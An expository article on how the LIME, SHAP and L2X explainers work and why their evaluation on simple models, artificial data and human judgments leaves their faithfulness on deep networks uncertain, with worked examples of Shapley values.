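# Testing LIME, SHAP and L2X on trained neural networks

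## How LIME, SHAP and L2X explain a prediction

LIME, SHAP and L2X are algorithms that explain a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by identifying which parts of the input, such as a text or an image, mattered to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, named after the paper. People want such methods mostly for deep neural networks, which pass an input through a long chain of nonlinear functions that nobody can read like a short formula. A doctor about to act on a network's output would like to know what it is based on, and so would an engineer repairing the network.

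### A beer review and its score

Users of the website BeerAdvocate review beers and give each up to five stars for its appearance, its smell and several other aspects. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) reprints one review of about sixty words. The reviewer had expected a different beer and doubts that this one is true to its style, but found it delicious. The reviewer then praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", mentions that there is little carbonation, and ends by noting an aroma of caramel. The beer got five stars for appearance and four for smell.

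A neural network can learn to predict these star ratings from the text alone. Lei and colleagues rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1, so this beer's rating for appearance becomes 1.0. Their scoring network turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector), processes the vectors one at a time while updating an internal state, and converts the final state into a score. Training adjusts the network's parameters, about 323,000 in one version, until the squared difference between its scores and the reviewers' ratings is small.

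Suppose the trained network gives this review 0.9 for look. The score could come from the phrase about the color, as most people would expect, or from "delicious", which is about taste. Someone who likes a beer tends to rate everything about it highly, and the ratings of different aspects in this collection have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a network could predict look quite well from a word about taste. We can't tell which words produced the 0.9 by reading the review or inspecting the network's 323,000 parameters.

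The target model is the trained network whose prediction someone wants to explain. An explainer is a method applied to the target model after training, without changing it. It divides the input into features, such as patches of an image, columns of a table, or tokens (words and punctuation marks) in a text, and explains the prediction in terms of them. LIME, L2X and the general-purpose version of SHAP use only the target model's inputs and outputs.

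The basic tool for explaining a prediction is masking, which means deleting a feature or replacing it with a neutral value to see how the prediction changes. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes omission, which deletes the word and shortens the text, from occlusion, which replaces it with a baseline. The usual baseline is a vector of zeros for text and a black patch for images. If masking "pleasant" lowers the score for look from 0.9 to 0.7, the word evidently mattered. But masking one word at a time is not enough. If "pleasant" and "brilliant" are each sufficient for a high score, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. An explainer that works by masking therefore has to try masking combinations of features.

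### Faithfulness and ground truth

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the target model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. If the beer network relied on "delicious", an explanation that highlights the ruby red-amber color is plausible but unfaithful. Camburu describes hospital data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them faster and more intensively. A faithful explanation of a model that had learned this pattern would list asthma as a reason to expect survival, which a doctor would find absurd.

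Asking people whether they like an explanation, or even whether it helps them, therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical explainer that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions with them, even though the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation.

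Checking an explanation requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the target model used. For a model that adds up a few weighted columns of a table, the weights provide this knowledge. But the decision process of a deep network trained on real data is unknown, as Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues stress in *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019), and that is why people wanted an explainer.

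### LIME: a straight-line fit around one input

LIME is based on the idea that a weighted sum of a review's words might reproduce a network's scores fairly well when the review is changed only slightly, even if the score depends on the input in a complicated way overall. Ribeiro and colleagues call this local fidelity. The weights of that sum are the explanation.

LIME first represents the review as a list with one entry for each distinct word. An entry is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. In the original review, every entry is 1. The list doesn't record where words occur, so a word that occurs several times is a single feature. For example, "a" occurs four times in the beer review, and LIME either keeps all four or removes all four. For images, each entry stands for a patch of similar neighboring pixels (a "super-pixel"), and setting it to 0 turns the patch gray.

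LIME then masks words in the review at random. It draws a random number, keeps that many randomly chosen words, and drops the rest. It runs the target model on the remaining words and records the score. Repeating this N times produces a small artificial dataset of N shortened versions of one review, each with the target model's score.

Versions that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME attaches a weight to each of them. Write $x$ for the original, $z$ for a masked version and $D$ for a distance between the two. The weight is

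$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence fades. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Between a list of ones and the same list with only a fraction $p$ of the ones left, it comes to $1-\sqrt{p}$. To get a feeling for the numbers, take $\sigma = 0.25$. A version that keeps 90% of the words then has a weight of 0.96, one that keeps half of them 0.25, and one that keeps a quarter 0.02. The last of these hardly affects the fit.

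The final step is a weighted linear regression. LIME looks for a function $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$, with one weight $w_i$ for each word, that makes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $f(z)$ is the target model's score for the masked version. (Ribeiro and colleagues write $g$ without the constant $w_0$; Lundberg and Lee include one when they restate the method.) A list of fifty weights is more than most readers can take in, so LIME also limits the number of words that may have a weight other than zero to some K. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable. LIME picks them with the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, and then fits the weights of the K survivors by ordinary least squares.

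LIME outputs K words with signed weights. For the beer review, these might be "pleasant" +0.15, "brilliant" +0.08 and "limited" −0.05. Words with positive weights raised the score, and words with negative weights lowered it. If the target model is a classifier with several classes, LIME explains the probability of each class separately.

LIME calls the target model once for every masked version of an input, and it repeats the whole process for each new input. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, with N = 5,000, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Inception, a large image network, took around ten minutes. The size of the training data doesn't affect the running time because LIME doesn't use that data.

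### SHAP: Shapley values and how to estimate them

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other explainers all describe a prediction in the same form, as a constant plus one contribution for each feature:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Here M is the number of features, and $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The explainers compute the contributions $\phi_i$ differently. Lundberg and Lee propose three conditions that the contributions should meet. Local accuracy requires the constant and the contributions to add up exactly to the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness requires a feature that the input lacks to get a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to the output in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its contribution in the first model is not lower than in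 the second. They prove that only one set of contributions meets all three conditions. Lloyd Shapley had already proposed it in game theory in 1953, as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players.

The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features can be added one by one. Suppose a network scores the empty text 0.5, "very" alone 0.5, "pleasant" alone 0.7, and "very pleasant" 0.9. If "very" comes first, it adds nothing, and "pleasant" then adds 0.4. If "pleasant" comes first, it adds 0.2, and "very" then adds 0.2. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 0.3 for "pleasant" and 0.1 for "very". They sum to 0.4, the difference between the scores for the full review and the empty text.

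For M features, write $f_x(S)$ for the target model's output on input $x$ when only the features in the set $S$ remain and the rest are masked. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The difference in the large parentheses is what feature $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: they can appear in $|S|!$ different orders ahead of it, and the remaining features in $(M-|S|-1)!$ orders after it.

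Few models accept an input with missing features, so $f_x(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, which is an average over all the inputs that agree with $x$ on those features. In practice, they simplify this with assumptions. If the features are independent, one can take the missing values from other examples and average the outputs. If the model is also linear, one can simply set each missing feature to its average value. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts these methods into a common notation, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call $f_x(S)$ the value function and list a still simpler choice, which is to take all missing values from one fixed baseline. This requires one call to the target model for each set $S$, compared with a hundred calls when averaging over a hundred reference examples.

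The formula is hard to compute exactly because it needs the model's output for every subset of the features, and M features have $2^M$ subsets. Twenty features have about a million. The beer review, with its 62 words, has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and a network that scored a thousand texts a second would take about 146 million years to score them all. The average review in the collection is more than twice as long. Some models have a structure that allows a shortcut. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For an arbitrary model, one has to estimate the Shapley values.

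The estimator is KernelSHAP. (SHAP also has variants for particular kinds of model, such as Deep SHAP for neural networks, which make use of the model's internal structure. KernelSHAP is the version that works on any model.) It has much in common with LIME: mask the input in various ways, run the target model, fit a weighted linear regression. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make the coefficients of that regression come out as the Shapley values. They found that one must drop LIME's penalty on the number of words, keep the squared error, and replace the distance-based weights with

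$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{M}{|S|}$ is the number of different sets of that size. KernelSHAP then chooses the $\phi_i$ to minimize

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\Bigl(f_x(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

SHAP weights masks quite differently from LIME. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. SHAP therefore gives the most weight to masks that show a word almost alone or remove it from an otherwise complete text, because these are the most informative under its scheme. LIME would give almost no weight to masks that show a word almost alone.

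For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero, which makes the weight infinite. An infinite weight requires a perfect fit, so KernelSHAP treats these two cases as constraints. $\phi_0$ must equal the output with everything masked, and $\phi_0$ plus all the contributions must equal the output for the complete input. KernelSHAP uses these two equations to eliminate two unknowns, then solves an ordinary regression for the others.

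The two-word review shows that this works. The constraints fix $\phi_0$ at 0.5 and the sum of the two contributions at 0.4. The two remaining masks, "very" alone and "pleasant" alone, have equal weights. Their squared errors are $(0.5-0.5-\phi_{very})^2$ and $(0.7-0.5-\phi_{pleasant})^2$. Under the constraint on the sum, the total error is smallest when $\phi_{very}$ is 0.1 and $\phi_{pleasant}$ is 0.3, the same values as before.

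Fitting the regression to all $2^M$ sets gives the exact answer but saves no computation, so KernelSHAP fits it to a sample of the sets. Because each masked text helps to estimate all the contributions at once, KernelSHAP needs fewer calls to the target model than older methods that sampled for each feature separately. Chen and colleagues estimate that both LIME and KernelSHAP still need thousands of evaluations of the target model for each input explained. KernelSHAP returns a signed number for every feature, in the units of the prediction.

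### L2X: a network that learns to select

L2X tries to find the K words of a review that, shown alone, would give a reader the most information about the score the target model assigns to the whole text.

Chen and colleagues make "the most" precise with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For two random quantities $A$ and $B$ it is

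$$I(A;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two are independent and grows as one of them tells more about the other. Let $X$ be an input, $S$ the set of K features selected from it, $X_S$ the selected features themselves, and $Y$ the target model's output. Chen and colleagues work mainly with classifiers, so $Y$ is a class drawn with the probabilities that the target model assigns: if it calls a film review 90% positive, then $Y$ is "positive" nine times out of ten. L2X looks for the selection rule that maximizes $I(X_S;Y)$, with the size of $S$ fixed at K.

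Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a realistic model, because it involves the probability of each class given only the selected words, averaged over every text that might surround them. Each possible selection has its own distribution, and the 62 words of the beer review allow about 107 billion selections of ten. L2X therefore uses a second neural network, which Chen and colleagues write as $g_\alpha$. This network takes the review with the vectors of all unselected words set to zero and learns to predict the output that the target model gave for the complete review. Its average log-probability for that output is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information, so the better it predicts, the more information the selected words must carry. The bound is tight when the network's predictions match the true conditional probabilities. L2X trains this predictor together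 with the selector, the network that picks the words, to raise the bound.

One obstacle remains. Neural networks learn by gradients: the training procedure nudges each parameter in the direction that improves the objective slightly. Selecting a word is all or nothing. A small change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the selection exactly as it was, so there is no slight improvement to follow. L2X therefore replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training, by means of a device known as the Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector gives each word $i$ a score $w_i$. L2X adds random noise $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and turns the results into shares that sum to one:

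$$C_i = \frac{\exp\bigl((w_i + G_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((w_j + G_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close this comes to choosing a single word. If two words have noisy scores of 2.0 and 1.8, their shares are 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues use. The shares change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through them.

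A single draw of this kind selects roughly one word. L2X makes K independent draws and keeps, for each word, the largest share that it received in any of them. (Two draws may land on the same word, so the effective number can be smaller than K.) It multiplies the vector of each word by the resulting number $V_i$, which leaves the chosen words almost intact and shrinks the others towards zero, and hands the product to the predictor. The complete training objective for a classifier is

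$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{y} P_m(y \mid X)\,\log g_\alpha(V \odot X,\, y)\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ and $\alpha$ are the parameters of the selector and the predictor, $P_m(y \mid X)$ is the probability that the target model gives to class $y$, and $\odot$ stands for the multiplication just described. The expectation runs over the training texts and the noise. For a target model that outputs a number, like the beer scorer, one can put a squared error in place of the logarithm, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes in a framework that covers all three explainers.

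After training, L2X stops adding noise. The selector scores the words of a new review in a single pass, and the K highest-scoring words are the explanation. This requires no regression or masks.

In L2X's objective, the target model appears only in the term $P_m(y \mid X)$, its output for the whole text. Masked texts go only to the predictor. L2X therefore needs one output from the target model for each training text and never queries it on a masked input, either in training or when explaining a prediction. Camburu incorrectly describes L2X as maximizing the mutual information between the model's prediction on a subset of features and its prediction on the full input, which would require masked queries. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues run the target model on masked reviews only after L2X has selected the words, to check whether the model predicts the same class from them. In the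 terms of *Explaining by Removing*, L2X trains a surrogate for the target model and masks the surrogate's inputs.

The user must choose K for L2X before training, and it then stays the same for every input. Chen and colleagues set it to ten words for film reviews and four image patches for handwritten digits. They think the choice is best left to the user, though K can also be tuned like any other setting. LIME also has a K, but it only caps the number of words in the regression, and the user can change it from one review to the next without retraining anything.

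An L2X explanation is a set of K words, ranked by the selector's scores. These scores do not add up to the prediction or show whether a word raised or lowered it. Camburu and colleagues therefore class L2X as a feature-selection method and LIME and SHAP as feature-additive ones. One can compare all three on the same review by reducing each explanation to a ranking of words by importance, although a correct additive explanation and a correct subset can rank the same words differently.

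## Why explainers were first tested on simple models

Because nobody knows which features a deep network trained on real data uses, researchers who proposed a new explainer looked for situations in which they knew the right explanation, or could argue that they did. Camburu and colleagues list four customary checks:

- Explain a model so simple that anyone can read off how it works, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree.
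- Generate artificial data from a formula, so that only certain features carry information about the answer, and train the target model on that.
- Assume that an accurate model behaves reasonably, and check whether the explainer picks reasonable features.
- Show people some explanations and test whether they can then predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

### LIME on small models, SHAP on tiny functions

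Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, using 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. They trained two kinds of model to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One was a sparse logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word present and converts the sum into a probability. The other was a decision tree, which classifies a review through a series of yes-or-no tests on its words. They limited both models to at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME could select up to ten words per review, based on 15,000 masked versions of that review. On average, it found more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both models and both collections.

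This is evidence of faithfulness that doesn't depend on human judgment. The trees were also a nontrivial test, since a greedy procedure that removes one word at a time did badly on them. Removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. But the score is lenient because it counts only how many of the words a tree used appear among LIME's ten. If a tree used three words, LIME could list those three along with seven irrelevant ones, rank the irrelevant ones on top, and still score 100%.

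Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation with models that are harder to read, including a forest of 1,000 trees and a support vector machine. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and checked whether LIME's weights correctly showed which predictions would change without those features. LIME beat all three alternatives. None of the target models in this simulation was a neural network. (The "NN" in their results stands for nearest neighbors.)

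Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with the way people divide credit. According to Camburu, one of their questions described three people who are paid as a group according to their highest score. They score 5, 4 and 0, so the group earns 5. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, credited the three people with 3, 2 and 0. These are also the Shapley values, which average what each person adds over every order in which the group could form. The top scorer adds 5 when joining before the runner-up and 1 when joining after, which averages to 3. The runner-up adds 4 when joining before the top scorer and nothing when joining after, which averages to 2. Camburu objects that Lundberg and Lee don't say how many people took part, who they were or what instructions they received.

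In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 people were shown a small decision tree for disease risk. A patient with both fever and cough had a risk of 80 instead of the expected 20, and the participants had to divide the extra 60 points between the two symptoms. They found an equal split most intuitive, and SHAP also divides the points this way. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), 33 people in the United States divided credit for a "sickness score" based on fever, cough and headache. The score followed one of four rules: AND, OR, XOR (exclusive or) or a plain sum. The methods based on Shapley values agreed with the participants' consensus in all twelve cases.

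These studies support the Shapley value as a definition of fair credit among people who already know the function. On a neural network, the explainer has to infer what the function does. Three yes-or-no symptoms have only eight possible masks, so one can compute the Shapley values exactly. For the 62 words of the beer review, the explainer has to estimate the values from a tiny fraction of the masks, and agreement with human intuition about fever and cough doesn't show how good that estimate is.

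### Why a linear model is an easy test

Take a linear model with coefficients $w_j$ and a constant $b$. Let $x_j$ be the value of feature $j$ in the input and $r_j$ the baseline that replaces it under masking. As before, $z_j$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is masked. The model's output on a masked input is then

$$f(z) = b + \sum_j w_j\bigl(r_j + z_j(x_j - r_j)\bigr) = \Bigl(b + \sum_j w_j r_j\Bigr) + \sum_j c_j z_j$$

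with $c_j = w_j(x_j - r_j)$. The output is a constant plus a fixed amount $c_j$ for each feature present.

LIME fits a function of this form. If its coefficients equal the $c_j$, the error on every masked version is zero, so the weighted sum of squared errors is also zero, its minimum, whatever the distance weights are. The distance weighting, including the width σ that the user has to choose, therefore does not affect the result. LIME only needs enough different masks to determine the unknowns (63 suitable ones for 62 words) and a limit K at least as large as the number of features in use.

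SHAP gives the same numbers. Adding feature $i$ to a set $S$ changes the output by $c_i$ whatever $S$ contains, so the average change over all orders is also $c_i$. This average is the Shapley value, and it equals the coefficient times the feature's distance from the baseline.

On a linear model, LIME and SHAP give the same correct values, and changing the baseline shifts those values by a known amount. A badly chosen σ or a small number of masks does not make them less accurate, so testing on a linear model cannot show whether these settings are suitable for a network.

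Logistic regression is slightly harder because it converts the sum into a probability, so the output is no longer linear. With enough samples, LIME still ranks the words correctly at any σ. If two masks are identical except that one keeps "delicious" and the other keeps "pleasant", they contain equally many words, so LIME gives them the same weight. The mask that keeps the word with the larger coefficient always has the higher output, so LIME ranks that word higher. The same comparison shows that Shapley values also rank the words correctly.

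The settings begin to matter as soon as features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains both "very" and "good", and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.5. LIME also gives each word 0.5 if all four masks are weighted equally. With σ = 0.25, however, the empty text has a weight of about one ten-millionth, so it has almost no effect on the fit. A linear model with a coefficient of 1 for each word and a constant of −1 fits the other three masks perfectly. The choice of σ has therefore doubled the importance of both words, an effect that no test on a linear model would have revealed.

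### Models that are only slightly harder

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) asked whether LIME's explanations make sense for very simple image models, a check to make before relying on them for deep networks. They proved that LIME's weights converge to fixed values as the number of masked images grows, and derived those values. For a linear model, the limiting weight of a super-pixel is the sum of each of its pixels' values times that pixel's coefficient. This agrees with the derivation above for a black baseline.

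Their other example is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is present in the image and extends over $p$ super-pixels, each of which goes dark when LIME masks it. LIME switches each super-pixel on with probability ½, so the whole shape is visible with probability $1/2^p$. If one of its super-pixels is certain to be on, the probability rises to $1/2^{p-1}$. For a very wide distance weighting, Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's weight is twice the difference between these two averages:

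$$2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^{p}}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

Experiments on handwritten digits with 1,000 masked images, the default number, came close to this value. Garreau and Mardaoui consider the explanations meaningful, since LIME singles out the super-pixels that contain the shape. But the weights shrink quickly as the shape spreads over more super-pixels. A shape within one super-pixel gives it a weight of 1, while a shape spread over four gives each 1/8, and one spread over ten gives each about 0.002, although the detector needs all of them. With ten super-pixels, the Shapley value of each would be 1/10, because each is added last in a tenth of all orders. Only about one in a thousand random masks would leave all ten visible, so the default sample would include about one such image, which is hardly enough to estimate the weights.

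The replacement color can also hide a region's importance. LIME normally replaces a super-pixel with its own average color. If the super-pixel was already nearly uniform, masking it barely changes the image, so LIME can give it a weight close to zero even when the model depends on it.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested LIME and SHAP on models that are sums of separate terms, so the true contribution of each term is known. A term can be a function of one feature or of several, as in $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4)$. For a term with several features, they added up the explainer's contributions for those features and compared the total with the term's true contribution.

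They generated 2,000 such formulas. All the tested methods' explanations became less accurate as the formulas had more features, more interactions, and more features in each interaction. SHAP did best. LIME failed to produce any explanation for a substantial share of the formulas.

They also trained models with the same additive structure on real data. Some were generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves. Others were sums of small neural networks, each given only some of the features. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explanation and the truth, where 0 means the contributions are in the right proportions.

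| Data | Target model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | sum of networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | sum of networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (credit) | sum of networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (digits) | sum of image networks | 0.253 | 0.049 |

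The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME. For data of this kind, LIME estimates a local slope for each feature, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiply that slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. For a curved term, the product is wrong even if the slope is right. At $x = 3$, the term $x^2$ contributes 9, but its slope is 6, so the method gives 6 times 3, or 18. Some of LIME's error therefore comes from this multiplication rather than from its slope estimates.

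The test is easier for SHAP than it looks. If two groups of features don't interact with each other, the Shapley values within each group add up exactly to that group's contribution, measured from its average. Carmichael and Scheirer compare only these totals, so exact Shapley values would have zero error however complex the interactions within a group are. SHAP's errors on the harder formulas probably come from estimating the values with a limited number of masks, though Carmichael and Scheirer blame assumptions such as the independence of features. Either way, their warning about networks is reasonable, because ordinary networks contain more interactions than these models, and an explainer that does poorly on these models should not be expected to do well on networks.

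### L2X on four formulas

Chen and colleagues evaluated L2X on artificial data. Each example consists of ten random numbers (the features) and a class, 0 or 1, drawn with a probability that depends on only some of the features:

- In the XOR task, the probability depends on the product $X_1X_2$. Neither feature tells anything about the class without the other.
- In "orange skin", it depends on the sum of the squares of the first four features, so the examples of one class lie around a sphere.
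- In the nonlinear additive task, it depends on $-100\sin(2X_1) + 2|X_2| + X_3 + e^{-X_4}$.
- In the switch task, the first feature decides whether the orange-skin rule applies to features 2 to 5 or the additive rule applies to features 6 to 9. The relevant features thus vary from one example to the next.

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on each dataset, then applied L2X, LIME, SHAP and three other explainers to the network rather than to the formula behind the data. They set L2X's K to the true number of relevant features. For each of 10,000 examples per task, they recorded the median rank each explainer gave the relevant features. L2X ranked them best on the additive and switch tasks. On XOR it tied for first with SHAP and DeepLIFT, an explainer that works backwards through the network's layers. All the methods were nearly perfect on orange skin.

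These tasks include strong interactions, so they are harder than any linear task. However, it is uncertain whether the networks used the features in the formula. Chen and colleagues write that one can "safely assume" they did because of the networks' error rates, but this is not a safe assumption for the additive task as they print it. The sine term is larger than 10 in size for about 94% of inputs, whereas the other three terms together average about 3, so the first feature alone determines the class of most examples. A network that ignored the other three features would still have a low error rate, and an explainer that correctly showed this would receive a lower score. The networks may well have used all four features, but their accuracy doesn't establish that they did.

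The median rank can also stay the same when an explainer wrongly ranks one relevant feature last. For example, if it ranks four relevant features 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 10th, the median is 2.5, the same as for a perfect ranking.

Camburu and colleagues object more broadly that artificial data may lead a network of any size to learn a simpler function than a real task would require. That would make the network easier to explain.

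Later benchmarks still use both sources of ground truth. OpenXAI, a public benchmark that Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues released in 2022, generates artificial data and also scores explanations of logistic regression models against the models' coefficients. Carmichael and Scheirer class it with the tests on controlled data, which don't guarantee that the trained model follows the intended rule. They also criticize other tests that use the coefficients of linear models as the correct answer for SHAP. By the derivation above, the correct SHAP value is the coefficient times the distance from the baseline. A word with a large coefficient should therefore get a SHAP value of zero if its value equals the baseline, but a test that expects the coefficient would count that zero as an error.

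### Assuming that an accurate model behaves reasonably

For networks trained on real data, researchers often judged explanations by common sense. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why the Inception network had mistaken an acoustic guitar in a photo for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which they took as a sign that the network was not acting unreasonably. Chen and colleagues trained a network that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 90% accuracy, then showed people only the ten words that L2X had selected from each review. The people's guess about the sentiment matched the network's output for 84.4% of 500 reviews.

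Chen and colleagues state that this test assumes the key words convey an attitude toward the film. An explainer that picked the most emotional words in each review would do well on it, regardless of which words the network had used.

Accurate models do not always use the features that people would. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, which lack these headers, the model's accuracy dropped to 57.3%, not much better than guessing. Anyone who had trusted the 94% accuracy and expected words about religion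 would have thought LIME was wrong, even though its explanation was faithful to the model.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) provides an example with neural networks. It consists of pairs of sentences, and a model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. As Camburu and colleagues recount, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that networks may rely heavily on a few telltale words, although one would expect a good model to compare the two sentences. "Outdoors" suggests implication, "tall" suggests neither, and "sleeping" suggests contradiction. These patterns are called annotation artifacts because they come from the way people produced the data.

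Suppose the first sentence is "Two children kick a ball in a park" and the second is "Two children are outdoors". The right answer is that the first implies the second. A network could reach that answer by comparing "park" with "outdoors", or by using "outdoors" alone and ignoring the first sentence. If an explainer highlighted only "outdoors", a human judge would think it defective, but it might be faithful to the network.

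Camburu and colleagues find the same assumption in a test by Pörner, Schütze and Roth (2018), in which a network predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. The test counts an explanation as correct if it points to the verb's subject. The subject determines the verb's form in grammar, but the network may have learned to use another clue.

### Asking people to predict the model's outputs

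The remaining check measures how well people predict a model's outputs on new inputs after seeing an explainer's explanations. The explainer that leads to better predictions is judged better. Camburu considers this arguably the most effective of the four checks because it resembles how people use explanations in practice, though it takes a lot of human effort with complex networks.

Success shows that the explanations contain useful information about the model's behavior, but not that they are faithful. People can learn from highlights, such as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation marks, that the model did not use to make its prediction.

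An explanation that people find sensible also may not help them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that SHAP's explanations agreed with human intuition in most cases, but it found no significant effect of SHAP on how well people did the task. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from roughly halving the odds of success to multiplying them by 2.6, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

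Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a biased classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model, a logistic regression on features from the Inception network, relied on the snow when classifying new photos. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf. At first, 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible cause and 10 trusted the model. After the students had seen LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. Camburu and colleagues accept that explainers can expose biases this drastic, but doubt that this shows how reliable explainers are when a network's bias is less obvious.

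## When one prediction has two correct explanations

Anyone who marks an explanation right or wrong assumes that the prediction has one right explanation. Camburu shows that it can have two, even for a model that consists of four rules:

- A film review that contains "very good" scores 0.9.
- Failing that, a review that contains "nice" scores 0.7.
- Failing that, a review that contains "good" scores 0.6.
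- Any other review scores 0.

The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. The first rule determines this score, so one can argue that "very" and "good" explain it and that "nice" had no effect. But if "good" is removed, "nice" keeps the score at 0.7, whereas "very" has no effect without "good". On this view, "nice" matters more than "very". Camburu considers both explanations correct.

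### Working out the two answers

The other words in the review never affect the score, so only "nice", "very" and "good" matter. Masking them in every possible way gives eight scores:

| Words left in the review | Score |
|---|---|
| none of the three | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| nice, very | 0.7 |
| nice, good | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| nice, very, good | 0.9 |

The Shapley value of a word averages what it adds over all six orders of the three words. The word comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In a sixth of them it comes second after one of the other words, and in the remaining sixth second after the other. This gives

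$$\phi_{good} = \tfrac13(0.6-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0.7)+\tfrac16(0.9-0)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.7)\approx 0.417$$

$$\phi_{nice} = \tfrac13(0.7-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0.6)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.9)\approx 0.367$$

$$\phi_{very} = \tfrac13(0-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0.7)+\tfrac16(0.9-0.6)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.7)\approx 0.117$$

The three values add up to 0.9, as they should. "Nice" comes close behind "good" and gets about three times as much as "very".

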